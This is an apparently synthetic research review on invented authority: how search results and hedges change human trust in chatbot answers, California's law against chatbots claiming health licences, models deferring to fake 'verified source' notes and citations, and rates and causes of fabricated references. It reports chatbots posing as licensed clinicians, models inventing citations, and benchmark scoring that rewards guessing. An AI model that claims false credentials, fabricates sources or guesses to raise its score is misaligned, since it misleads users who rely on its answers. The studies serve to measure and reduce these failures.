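To measure the effect of checking answers, researchers have to randomly assign who checks them. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Catch Me if You Search*. They had three language models write a true answer, a slightly wrong one and a badly wrong one to each question from a set drawn from a test of common misconceptions. They divided 560 people into three groups. One group saw only the question and answer, another also saw screenshots of Google's top three results for the question, and the third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results.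 Everyone rated the answers' accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Answer | No search results | Results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

People who saw search results trusted wrong answers less but did not lose trust in true answers, and those who had searched for themselves trusted true answers more. The effect of checking depends on what the reader finds, and in this experiment about nine in ten sets of search results contained a correct answer. The results were also for the question itself, independent of the AI's answer. A model's own citations might be worse evidence, especially if the model picked them to fit a false answer.

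Even when they could see search results, people rated answers with minor errors at about 3.4, above the middle of the scale. Participants who said they enjoy hard thinking did better than others only on the major errors, though they were more confident in all their ratings.

### What helps readers notice errors

Researchers have tested several changes to how chatbots present answers. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, coloured the numbers that the model had low confidence in. Kim and colleagues had the AI begin some answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, combined a similar phrase with sources that either matched the answer or were unrelated to it. These studies measured different outcomes, so the effect sizes in this table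 are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | People in the experiment | Outcome | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results beside the answer (Nahar and colleagues) | 560 | Accuracy rating of major errors (1–5) | 3.01 | 2.65 |
| Colouring doubtful numbers (Spatharioti and colleagues) | 120 | Correct decisions on a question where the model tended to err | 26% | 53–58% |
| "I'm not sure, but" (Kim and colleagues) | 404 | Correct answers overall | 64% | 73% |
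| "I'm not sure" beside a source button (Sohn and colleagues) | 6 | Sources opened | 30% | 70% |

Spatharioti and colleagues asked people to choose between two cars for a delivery business by comparing cargo space with length. In their first experiment, with 90 people, one comparison involved a car whose cargo space the AI model tended to get wrong. On that question, 47% of people using the model chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using an ordinary search engine. Nobody who received a wrong answer tried rephrasing the question or looking up one of the cars separately. They also rated the model's results as highly as search engine users rated theirs.

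In the second experiment, a number appeared in red when the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. The red numbers worked by prompting people to ask again. On the difficult question, 15 of the 31 people who had asked for the whole comparison in one query did so, while almost nobody did without the colours.

This experiment was a favourable test because the researchers had set up the model so that errors were likely only in its first reply to the difficult question, and asking again usually produced the right figures. A real chatbot may repeat its mistake, or assign a high probability to a false number, in which case the number does not turn red.

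Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting, which lowered trust by 0.157 points, more than links had raised it. Trust fell further when the answer had only orange marks for doubtful statements than when it also had green marks for well-supported ones. They state in their abstract that highlighting makes people less trusting whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but no version of the answers had green marks alone. Lower trust is an improvement only when the answer is wrong. Li and Aral didn't measure whether people judged the answers correctly, so their result doesn't show whether the colours helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

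**Hedging.** The benefit of "I'm not sure, but" has a similar caveat. Kim and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was right exactly half the time and added the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges helped because they made people rely less on an AI that was wrong half the time. People who saw no AI answers did best, with 74% correct, and the hedges only brought the others back to about that level. With an AI that is nearly always right, random hedges could push people away from good answers.

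The wording of the hedge also mattered. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" raised accuracy only to 68%, not significantly higher than with no hedge.

The study by Sohn and colleagues was a pilot with six participants, so its results are weak evidence. After opening a source, people accepted the AI's answer 58% of the time if the source matched it and 16% of the time if it did not. A careful reader should treat citations this way, but doing so doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Half of the AI's answers were right in each condition, so some of the answers people rejected for having an irrelevant source were true.

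The pilot's figures also imply that when people didn't open the source, they accepted nearly every answer with an irrelevant source but only about 62% of answers with a matching one. This is odd, because readers should find it hard to tell the two kinds of source apart without opening them.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that providing sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept correct ones. This result and the finding that links raise trust on average can both be true, because a real source helps some readers discover an error while reassuring others who never open it. In its discussion, the paper assumes that junk sources and broken links would not help.

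How easily a reader can reach the evidence probably also matters. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier work in which people engaged more with sources when the evidence was built into the page, for example behind a dropdown button. The search results in Nahar's experiment worked for a similar reason, since people could read them without clicking. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that ranks the doubtful parts of a long answer and suggests what to do about each. In a study with 18 people, it made checking more efficient than confidence marks alone did.

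General warnings seem to do less. Li and Aral showed one group a text about how AI search works, including its advantages and known faults, and trust in the answers stayed the same on average. But they also assured this group that the system could substantially reduce errors, so the text wasn't purely a warning.

Some remedies that improve judgement make people like the product less. People who saw search results in Nahar's experiment rated the model lower overall, about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55. Kim's participants were less willing to use the system when it said "I'm not sure". Links, by contrast, make people trust answers more, even when few open them. A company that chose features by user satisfaction alone would keep the links and drop the warnings.

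### When the chatbot claims a licence

These experiments all tested links, or marks and phrases that express doubt. None attributed an AI answer to a named expert or had the chatbot claim to be a doctor, so they can't show how much either would add to trust. The closest evidence comes from experiments without AI, such as the one in which people found nonsense more credible when it was attributed to an invented physicist than to an invented guru.

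Li and Aral tested one invented authority, the opinion of other users. They told one group that a certain percentage of users had found the AI's information on the topic helpful. The percentages were random numbers, from 65 to 95 for some answers and from 5 to 35 for others. People trusted answers with low percentages 0.213 points less than answers with high ones, a difference more than twice the effect of adding links. A made-up figure can therefore change trust even without a link. But this comparison doesn't show that a high percentage raises trust compared with showing no percentage, and approval from other users is a different kind of authority from a medical licence.

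A false licence may be more dangerous than a false link, which supports only one statement. The licence lends authority to everything the chatbot writes in the conversation, including advice without citations. It also gives readers less reason to look for sources, since patients don't usually ask a doctor for references.

California outlawed this kind of claim with the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which the governor approved on 11 October 2025. The state already banned people from posing as licensed health professionals. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) traces these bans back to 1980 and explains that they explicitly covered only individuals and corporations. That left room to argue about who, if anyone, broke the law when a chatbot called itself a nurse.

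According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), the new law extends the bans to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses terms, letters or phrases falsely implying a health care licence. The bans cover the system's "advertising or functionality", so a company with honest advertisements still violates them if its chatbot introduces itself as a psychiatrist. The licensing authorities that oversee human professionals can act against violators. One of them, the Medical Board of California, supported the bill. Its *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists plans to publicize the law in the board's newsletter and to work with the state's consumer affairs department on an enforcement code for such cases.

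The law makes the false claim itself an offence, so a regulator doesn't need to measure how many users believed it. A chatbot like "Emilie", the character at the centre of Pennsylvania's lawsuit, would be an obvious target. But the law covers only whether an AI system appears to hold a health care licence. A chatbot that invents a quotation from a real neurologist, or cites a clinical trial that never took place, has not claimed to be licensed.

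## Do language models also defer to invented authority?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug often sees only its summary of the web pages it retrieved. An invented expert on one of those pages can mislead the model and, through its summary, the person. Models also read claims attributed to sources when they grade other models' answers. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that an attribution can change a model's answer, though not always in favour of the attributed claim.

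### An anonymous "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the questions with a note attributing a wrong answer to an unnamed source ("According to the verified source, the answer is..."). In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been right without it.

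The wording of the note also mattered. Kumar and Chopra tried four strengths of wording on five of the models, always with the same wrong answer. A hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the "verified source" changed the most. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar pattern in three small models answering medical questions. The more expert the supposed source of a wrong hint, the more the models followed it.

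Kumar and Chopra also tested a user who claimed to be "a domain expert" and gave the same wrong answer. In most models, this changed fewer answers than the verified source did. To find out whether the two cues work the same way, they measured how each one shifted the numbers inside a model, then cancelled that shift while the model answered. In Qwen3.5, cancelling the source shift cut agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 percentage points and agreement with wrong users by 16.8. Cancelling the user shift cut agreement with wrong sources by 10.8 points and agreement with wrong users by 41.6. Training a model not to give in to its users may therefore leave it almost as easy to mislead with a false source.

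### True claims with invented citations

The largest test of citations is AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts described in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026). It builds on FalseCite, a set of false claims paired with misleading citations from *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026). Three models, especially GPT-4o-mini, made more errors when FalseCite's citations were present. AuthorityBench adds true claims and pairs both kinds with real and fabricated citations, in general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each claim also appears without a citation, for comparison.

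Its main result is that fabricated citations raised errors on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points. This is puzzling at first, because a model that relies on an invented source supporting a true claim should answer correctly.

The scoring explains this. An AI judge, Qwen3-8B, received each answer, the citation's details and a label stating whether the claim was true, then marked the answer as either a hallucination or not. The error rate is the share of answers, excluding refusals, that it marked as hallucinations. An error on a false claim means the model went along with it, and Khurana and colleagues take an error on a true claim to mean that the model denied it.

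| Model | Errors on true claims with a fabricated citation | Rise due to the citation (points) | Effect of a fabricated citation on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 | Fewer errors |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 | More errors |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 | More errors |
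| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 | No clear change |

If errors on true claims are denials, the first three models rejected more claims of both kinds when a citation was attached, so they were not deferring to the citations. Their errors rose on true claims and fell on false ones. Only the models that made more errors on false claims when a citation was attached behaved as deference predicts, and the effect on those claims was at most 4.6 points.

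The judge saw the citation's details but gave each answer a single yes-or-no verdict, so it may also have marked some answers as hallucinations for accepting a true claim and repeating the invented reference as if it were real. Khurana and colleagues don't print the judge's instructions, so it is unclear how often this happened. Two researchers who graded 1,500 of the answers agreed with each other 90.7% of the time, but they too gave only a yes or no.

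Khurana and colleagues' figures for two of their seven models don't support their statement that every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations. Gemma 3 4B, for example, made errors on 42.2% of false claims that had no citation.

Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points. But many of these citations were misgrounded. Half of all citations in the benchmark came from a different field than the claim. The general knowledge claims, drawn from Wikipedia, had no scholarly references, so their "real" citations came from papers and cases in the other three fields. A citation to a medical journal is a good reason to doubt a claim about a film. This may partly explain why errors were highest in general knowledge, where they reached 78% for Llama on true claims with fabricated citations.

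Legal claims were the most resistant, and often showed no significant rise in errors. Khurana and colleagues suggest that the distinctive form of legal citations makes models less likely to accept weak evidence. But the resistance depended on the citation looking legal. DeepSeek made errors on 7.0% of legal claims with legal citations and 35.7% of those with citations from other fields.

An invented article in *Nature* had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal. The benchmark draws on 480 publications in four tiers of prestige, and error rates differed by at most 3.7 points between tiers, with no steady trend in any model.

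### Users, documents and tools

The documents a model retrieves may contradict the user. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, tested this with passages from Wikipedia. They made a second version of each passage with a wrong answer, such as New York in place of Egypt, and reworded the rest. They put one version in the prompt as a database result and the other as part of the user's message. All six models were misled more often when the wrong version came from the user than when it came from the database, in extreme cases about three times as often.

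Li and colleagues call this authority bias and attribute it to undue trust in humans. A simpler explanation may be that models answered from the user's passage because the user asked them to. In the study's prompt, the user's message began "Please read the following paragraphs and answer my questions" and then gave the passage.

The researchers tried two common remedies. Training one of the models on examples helped when the swapped answer was an obvious misfit, but not when it was plausible. Asking models to pick the more credible passage before answering failed because five models chose correctly only 49% to 59% of the time, close to chance. When given only the correct passage, they answered 88% to 94% of questions correctly.

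The remedy that worked best did the checking outside the model that answers:

1. ChatGPT finds sentences in the two passages that contradict each other.
2. A fact-checking program splits these sentences into single facts and searches Google for each one.
3. The results give each passage a credibility score, which goes into the prompt for the final answer.

This takes extra time and computing. The task here was also easy, because a web search can usually show which of two names appears in a Wikipedia article. Checking a disputed medical claim would be harder.

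Kumar and Chopra found the opposite, with most models trusting sources more than users. Their models were newer, and developers have since worked to make models agree less with users. Their source was also labelled "verified", while Li's database passages were not.

Labels can change which document a model cites even when they barely change its answer. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave three models ten documents per question, only one of which contained the answer, and labelled each document as written by a human or by a language model. In one test of Mistral, a language model had written the document containing the answer. With accurate labels, 42.1% of Mistral's citations were correct, compared with 52.7% when the researchers swapped the labels so that this document appeared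 to be the human one. The share of correct answers was almost the same, at 73.0% and 73.8%. GPT-4 and Llama 3 also favoured documents labelled as human-written.

How a claim reaches a model might also matter. Many models can call tools, such as a search engine or a database, and the system returns the output as a specially marked message called a tool result. Some systems also let a model save notes and look them up later. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, describes a possible failure in which a model guesses that a customer is on the enterprise plan, saves the guess, and four days later gets it back in a form that looks like a database record.

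Bronder tested Claude Opus 5 on a made-up task in which it had to give the colour code of an item or abstain. When a tool result contained a wrong code, the model gave that code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the experiment. When the wrong code appeared in one of the model's own earlier messages, the model never gave it. A third experiment gave reason to doubt that this difference arose because tool results carry special authority. Bronder told the model in advance to expect two records, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text. The model gave the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in all 60 when the text did.

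Adopting the code may have been reasonable, because the model had no other evidence about the item. More worryingly, marking the record "unchecked" and adding other details did not help. The model still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials, and it used correct records in only 3 of 12 trials, down from 11. In a separate run where the model could check the code with a reliable tool, it did so every time and made no errors.

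### Recommending papers by prestige

AuthorityBench found that prestige hardly mattered, but Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, report that it does. They gave eight models 250 research questions in computer science, each with a list of ten papers, and asked for the one that best addressed the question. The list showed each paper's title, abstract, venue and citation count, along with its authors' affiliations and h-indexes. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

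The researchers then swapped these details between high- and low-prestige papers without changing the titles or abstracts. In one list, they swapped the details of a paper from a leading conference with 767 citations and a paper from a minor venue with 60. After these swaps, the models' recommendations changed in 39.2% of cases. In another version, the researchers gave middling papers inflated details, and 21.7% of recommendations changed.

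Jinadu and colleagues treat every such change as evidence of bias. But they ran each prompt only once, with the models' usual random sampling, so some recommendations would have changed even if the list had stayed the same. And after the exchange, only 40.9% of the changed recommendations went to a paper with a higher prestige score.

The models' overall choices are better evidence, since random changes should largely cancel out. The originally prestigious papers made up 30% of the lists and received 52.1% of recommendations. Once they carried the details of low-prestige papers, they received 32.5%. Prestige clearly influenced the choice, but the low-prestige papers rose only from 11.8% to 20.2%, which matched their 20% share of the lists.

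Inflated details had less effect. The models chose papers with them 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. Chance is a poor baseline, however, because models had tended to pass over middling papers before.

The two studies can both be right, because they set different tasks. In AuthorityBench, a model gets one claim, which it can often judge correctly without a source, and a single citation, so a better journal name adds little. Jinadu's models had to choose among ten papers on the same topic, several of which might answer the question well, so prestige could break ties. The models could also compare the papers' prestige directly, using several numbers as well as the venue.

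AuthorityBench's tiers also cover a narrow range, since even the lowest contains publications that a scholar might cite. The "verified source" and medical hints varied authority much more, either from a tentative suggestion to a confident endorsement or between people of different expertise. If some models distrust an invented citation while others accept it, a famous journal could also strengthen both reactions, so the average effect would be small.

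How a question is asked can reverse a model's preference. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but tended to pick the algorithm when they had to choose whose predictions to rely on, even when the human had done better.

### When reputation is good evidence

Giving more weight to reputable sources is often correct. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026), a different benchmark with the same name, tested this on 120 yes-or-no questions about topics such as medicine and current affairs. One asked whether drinking water with meals dilutes stomach juices enough to affect digestion. The Mayo Clinic's website says it causes no problems, while some lifestyle blogs claim it hinders digestion.

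Each question came with ten web pages, some from prominent sites and some from obscure ones. A model rated the sites by their addresses, without reading the pages or the question, and then answered using only the top-rated pages. Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 58.3% with all ten pages, 76.7% with only the top-rated page, and 51.7% with only the page that seemed most relevant. All five models did best when they selected pages by reputation.

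The test somewhat favours relying on reputation, because Yao and colleagues chose topics on which obscure sites often mislead. They also note that a respected specialist's blog can be a better guide to its subject than a famous news site. Still, the result shows that a model that ignored reputation would give worse answers to questions like these.

A web address is hard to fake, whereas anyone can type "verified source" into a document. A page fetched from the Mayo Clinic's site comes from the clinic, which has a reputation to lose if the page is wrong. A model would be right to rely on the "verified source" label if a developer attached it only to material that someone had checked, but the label doesn't show whether the developer did so.

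Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative 0.1. By Bayes' rule, it should switch only if such a note is more than nine times as likely to endorse the alternative when the alternative is right as when it is wrong. Weighting a source by its reputation is reasonable when the source made the claim and its record on such questions justifies the weight. It becomes a bias when the model gives the same weight to a name or label that nobody has checked, or to prestige irrelevant to the question.

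It can be hard to tell whether prestige is relevant to the question. Jinadu and colleagues count its influence as bias because the user asked for relevance and the model didn't disclose that it was using something else. They would not object if the user had asked for highly cited work. But a user who wants the paper that "best addresses" a question presumably also wants sound results, and publication in a selective venue is some evidence that results are sound.

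A model's explanation doesn't reliably show whether prestige affected its recommendation. When Jinadu and colleagues firmly told the models to ignore prestige, the share of explanations that mentioned it fell from 31.6% to 7.6%. The share of recommendations that changed with the papers' details fell less, from 44.2% to 31.4%, though random sampling accounts for some of the remaining changes. A user who wants to rule out prestige can remove the names, venues and citation counts before asking.

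## How often do models invent sources, and where does the habit begin?

Models invent authorities as well as defer to them. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when a model can't search. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models for the missing reference, including its title, authors, journal, year and identifier, a code that leads to the paper's record. A program searched four scholarly indexes for each title the models gave, and the researchers reviewed the possible matches by hand.

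In 55.4% of the 24,518 responses, the title matched no paper in the indexes. Another 30.9% named a real paper with a working identifier, 12.0% named a real paper without one, and the model declined in the remaining 1.7%. These figures include models dating back to 2023, some of them very small. The five models from 2026 fabricated the reference in 35.3% of responses and got every field right in 31.8%.

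A model that names a real paper may still describe it wrongly, and the mistake is usually in the authors:

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors correct in those references | Every field correct, out of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

The model typically got the first author right and invented the others. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the papers supported the passages, so even a reference with every field correct could be misgrounded.

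Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to name a source in 52.1% of its responses. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of the time, compared with 13.0% for Sonnet 4.5, an older model that hardly ever declined. Opus 4.8 named a real paper in 37.7% of its responses, about half the rate of Opus 4.6, so it probably declined many passages for which Opus 4.6 found a real paper. Some of those refusals may still have been wise, since a paper can be real but wrong for the passage.

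### Why the published rates disagree

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) audited 69,557 citations from ten small and mid-sized models, on about a hundred topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. A program compared each citation with three databases and scored it from 0 to 100, based mostly on the title and partly on the authors and year. Naser counted any citation that scored below 80 as hallucinated, which gave rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

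With the bar at 65, the range shrinks to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and Haiku 4.5 drops to 22.8%. The lower bar is probably more accurate, because the higher one counts many real papers with garbled details as inventions. Naser had another AI model search the web for 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, and it judged 71 of them real.

The audit's overall rates are also too low for models working from memory. In some prompts, Naser gave the models a list of real papers and asked them to pick five. The totals seem to include these prompts, because the rates for open requests are much higher than the overall 41.7%. At the strict bar, models failed on 74.1% of citations when asked for recent work and 55.0% when asked for foundational work.

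The open requests also required models to list at least eight papers and to cite only those they were confident existed, so a model that could recall only five real papers could not meet both requirements.

Naser found no invented citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that explicitly told the models not to cite anything. Naser concludes from this that models invent citations only when asked for them, but the result doesn't show what happens when a person asks an ordinary question and the model adds a reference unasked.

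Older figures are even harder to compare. As Naser recounts, Walters and Wilder (2023) had two models write short literature reviews on 42 topics, and found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. The 35.3% for the models of 2026 is higher than GPT-4's rate, but the difference in tasks explains this better than a decline in the models does. A model writing a review can choose to cite well-known papers, while Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference to fit one specific passage. They also chose 50 of their 69 passages because the published version had contained a fabricated reference at that point, so there may have been no obvious paper to cite.

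Tools with retrieval make other kinds of errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the published error rate for legal research tools with retrieval as 17% to 33%. That figure comes from *Hallucination-Free?* and includes misgrounded answers, so it covers more than invented sources, though writers often quote it alongside fabrication rates.

| Test | What the model could use | What counts as an error | Rate |
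|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues, models from 2026 | Memory | A response whose title matches no indexed paper | 35.3% |
| Naser, strict bar | Memory, and for some prompts a list of real papers | A citation that doesn't closely match a database record | 11.4–56.8% |
| Naser, lower bar | The same | The same, with more tolerance for garbled details | 9.3–23.8% |
| *Hallucination-Free?* | A search of legal records | An answer that is wrong or misuses its source | 17–33% |
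| *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* | Web search | A web address that the model made up | 3–13% |

The rates also have different denominators. One is a share of responses, while others are shares of citations, answers or web addresses. Refusals lower the rate per response without making any citation more reliable. Models can be meaningfully compared only within a single test, and even then the result can depend on the matching rule.

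### Facts that appear only once

Next-token prediction explains why a base model writes references, but not why it gets them wrong when the right ones are in its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would make some errors even if its training text contained no mistakes.

Their argument starts from an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this after a fashion, because it gives every statement a probability, and one can call a statement valid when its probability exceeds a cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from small corrections,

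share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

Models seldom misspell words because correct spelling follows patterns, which make it easy to tell from misspelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday can't tell the true date from the 364 false ones, and if it gives a date, it will almost certainly be wrong.

How often models invent facts depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training text. Suppose the text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. If the text continued a little longer, about one in five of the additional mentions would probably be of a birthday that hadn't appeared before. (The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.) A base model imitates such text, so about a fifth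 of the birthdays it produces should also be for people whose birthdays it hasn't seen.

The exact result holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ once-seen share − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

W is the number of possible wrong answers, N the number of training examples, and δ the model's calibration error, or how far its probabilities depart from actual frequencies. With a once-seen share of 20%, 364 wrong dates, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.0050, or about 19%.

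Kalai and Vempala found an earlier form of this link in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), simulations by Miao and Kearns have since confirmed the theory's prediction that a model hallucinates more when its training set contains more novelty.

The 2023 paper's claim is limited to calibrated models, so it is less fatalistic than its title sounds. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would be poor at imitating human text, which is the goal of the first stage of training.

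### Do references fit the theory?

References fit this account less well than birthdays do. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that authors publish to be noticed. A paper's title appears on the author's web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other papers' reference lists. Few titles should therefore appear only once, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the network itself, because it stores titles less reliably than a database would.

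The audits offer some support for this second explanation. For every developer with models of several sizes in the test by Topaz and colleagues, the smallest model named the fewest real papers. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave a real paper with a working identifier in 2.2% of responses, compared with 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. The once-seen bound depends on the training text and not on the size of the network, so it can't explain why a larger network trained on the same text would do better. The evidence isn't conclusive, because developers may also train models of different sizes on different text.

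The form of the errors also suggests that the models had encountered many of the real papers in training, since they could not otherwise have corrupted the titles. Of the citations that failed Naser's strict matching standard, 58.3% were close enough to a real record to pass the looser one, and 31% looked like corrupted versions of real titles. Only 6.0%, or about 2.5% of all citations in the audit, resembled nothing in the databases.

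Rarity still matters, whichever explanation is right. Failures at the strict bar were least common in AI research (26.6%), which has many free papers and much discussion online, and most common in structural engineering (50.1%), which publishes mainly in subscription journals. Naser also cites a study in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Titles that appear more often in the training text may be easier for a model to recall.

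### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know a reference. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. They reviewed ten popular tests, and nine give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing the year of a dissertation correctly, guessing earns it 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns it none.

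Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor the one that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but scored slightly lower on accuracy because it had fewer right answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. If answering should be worthwhile only above a confidence of t, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points, with one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

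p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) A model that is 80% sure of a reference should give it, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% it should abstain, because it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. A threshold of 0.9 makes the penalty 9 points, and a threshold of zero gives the ordinary test, in which a guess costs nothing.

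In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models from 2025. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On the ordinary test, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at that score would have dropped it. When the question included a stated one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. With penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the penalty was stated in the instructions. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

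This is good evidence that the models were overconfident and that ordinary scoring hides it. It is weaker evidence that such scoring made them overconfident. Kalai and colleagues reason that developers choose their data and training methods by these scores, which is plausible, but their experiment changed the instructions and the scoring, not the training. It also used short questions with one right answer, whereas several papers would usually suit a person asking for a reference. Measuring how post-training affects citations requires comparing the same model at different stages of training, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) does.

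### Real names, false titles

Invented references often pair real names with false titles because each part of a reference follows different patterns in the training text, and the title is the hardest to reproduce.

Models learn journal names well because a journal's name appears in thousands of reference lists, and only a few dozen journals are likely for any given topic. They also learn prominent researchers' surnames well, because those names often appear near the words of their field. A title is harder to reproduce because every word has to be right. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each word of a twelve-word title right, its chance of getting the whole title right is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54%. Once it writes one wrong word, it completes the title with words that fit the error.

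The accuracy of each field in Topaz and colleagues' test fits this explanation. When models named a real paper with a working identifier, they got the journal right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the full author list only 51.7%. Models probably do better on first authors than coauthors because in-text citations such as "Marsh et al., 2019" repeat the first surname and the year but omit the other names. Identifiers are nearly arbitrary strings, so one with a single wrong digit won't lead to the right paper. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

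Because a model chooses each word partly at random, the sources it invents also vary between attempts. In Naser's audit, 88.9% of the citations a model gave in at least two of three runs matched a real record, compared with 28.6% of those it gave in only one. The lists of real papers supplied to the models may exaggerate this contrast, since a model that picks from the same list three times will naturally repeat itself.

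The author names in invented references aren't always real. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that authors in non-existent references were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match any researcher's publication record. Those who did match were unusually prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in comparable real references. Famous names, like famous journals, are more likely to appear in invented references because they appear often in the model's training data.

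### Into the scientific record

Zhao and colleagues found these names while auditing 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. The first three are preprint servers, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. PubMed Central is an archive of biomedical journal articles.

Even before chatbots, some references matched no record because of typing errors or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure how far the share of unmatched titles has risen above its level before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and attribute the excess to language models. They don't label individual references as fake. The share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from the middle of 2024.

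| Collection | Non-existent references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

From these figures they estimate 146,932 non-existent references for the whole of 2025. The number is less exact than it looks, because their data end in August and they assume that the trend continued. Nearly two-thirds of the August total also comes from PubMed Central, of which they examined a 10% sample. Still, the attribution to language models is convincing, because fields and individual papers whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing have more non-existent references.

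These rates are far below the 35.3% from the laboratory partly because they are shares of all references, most of which people probably found without AI. Authors also catch some invented references before publishing.

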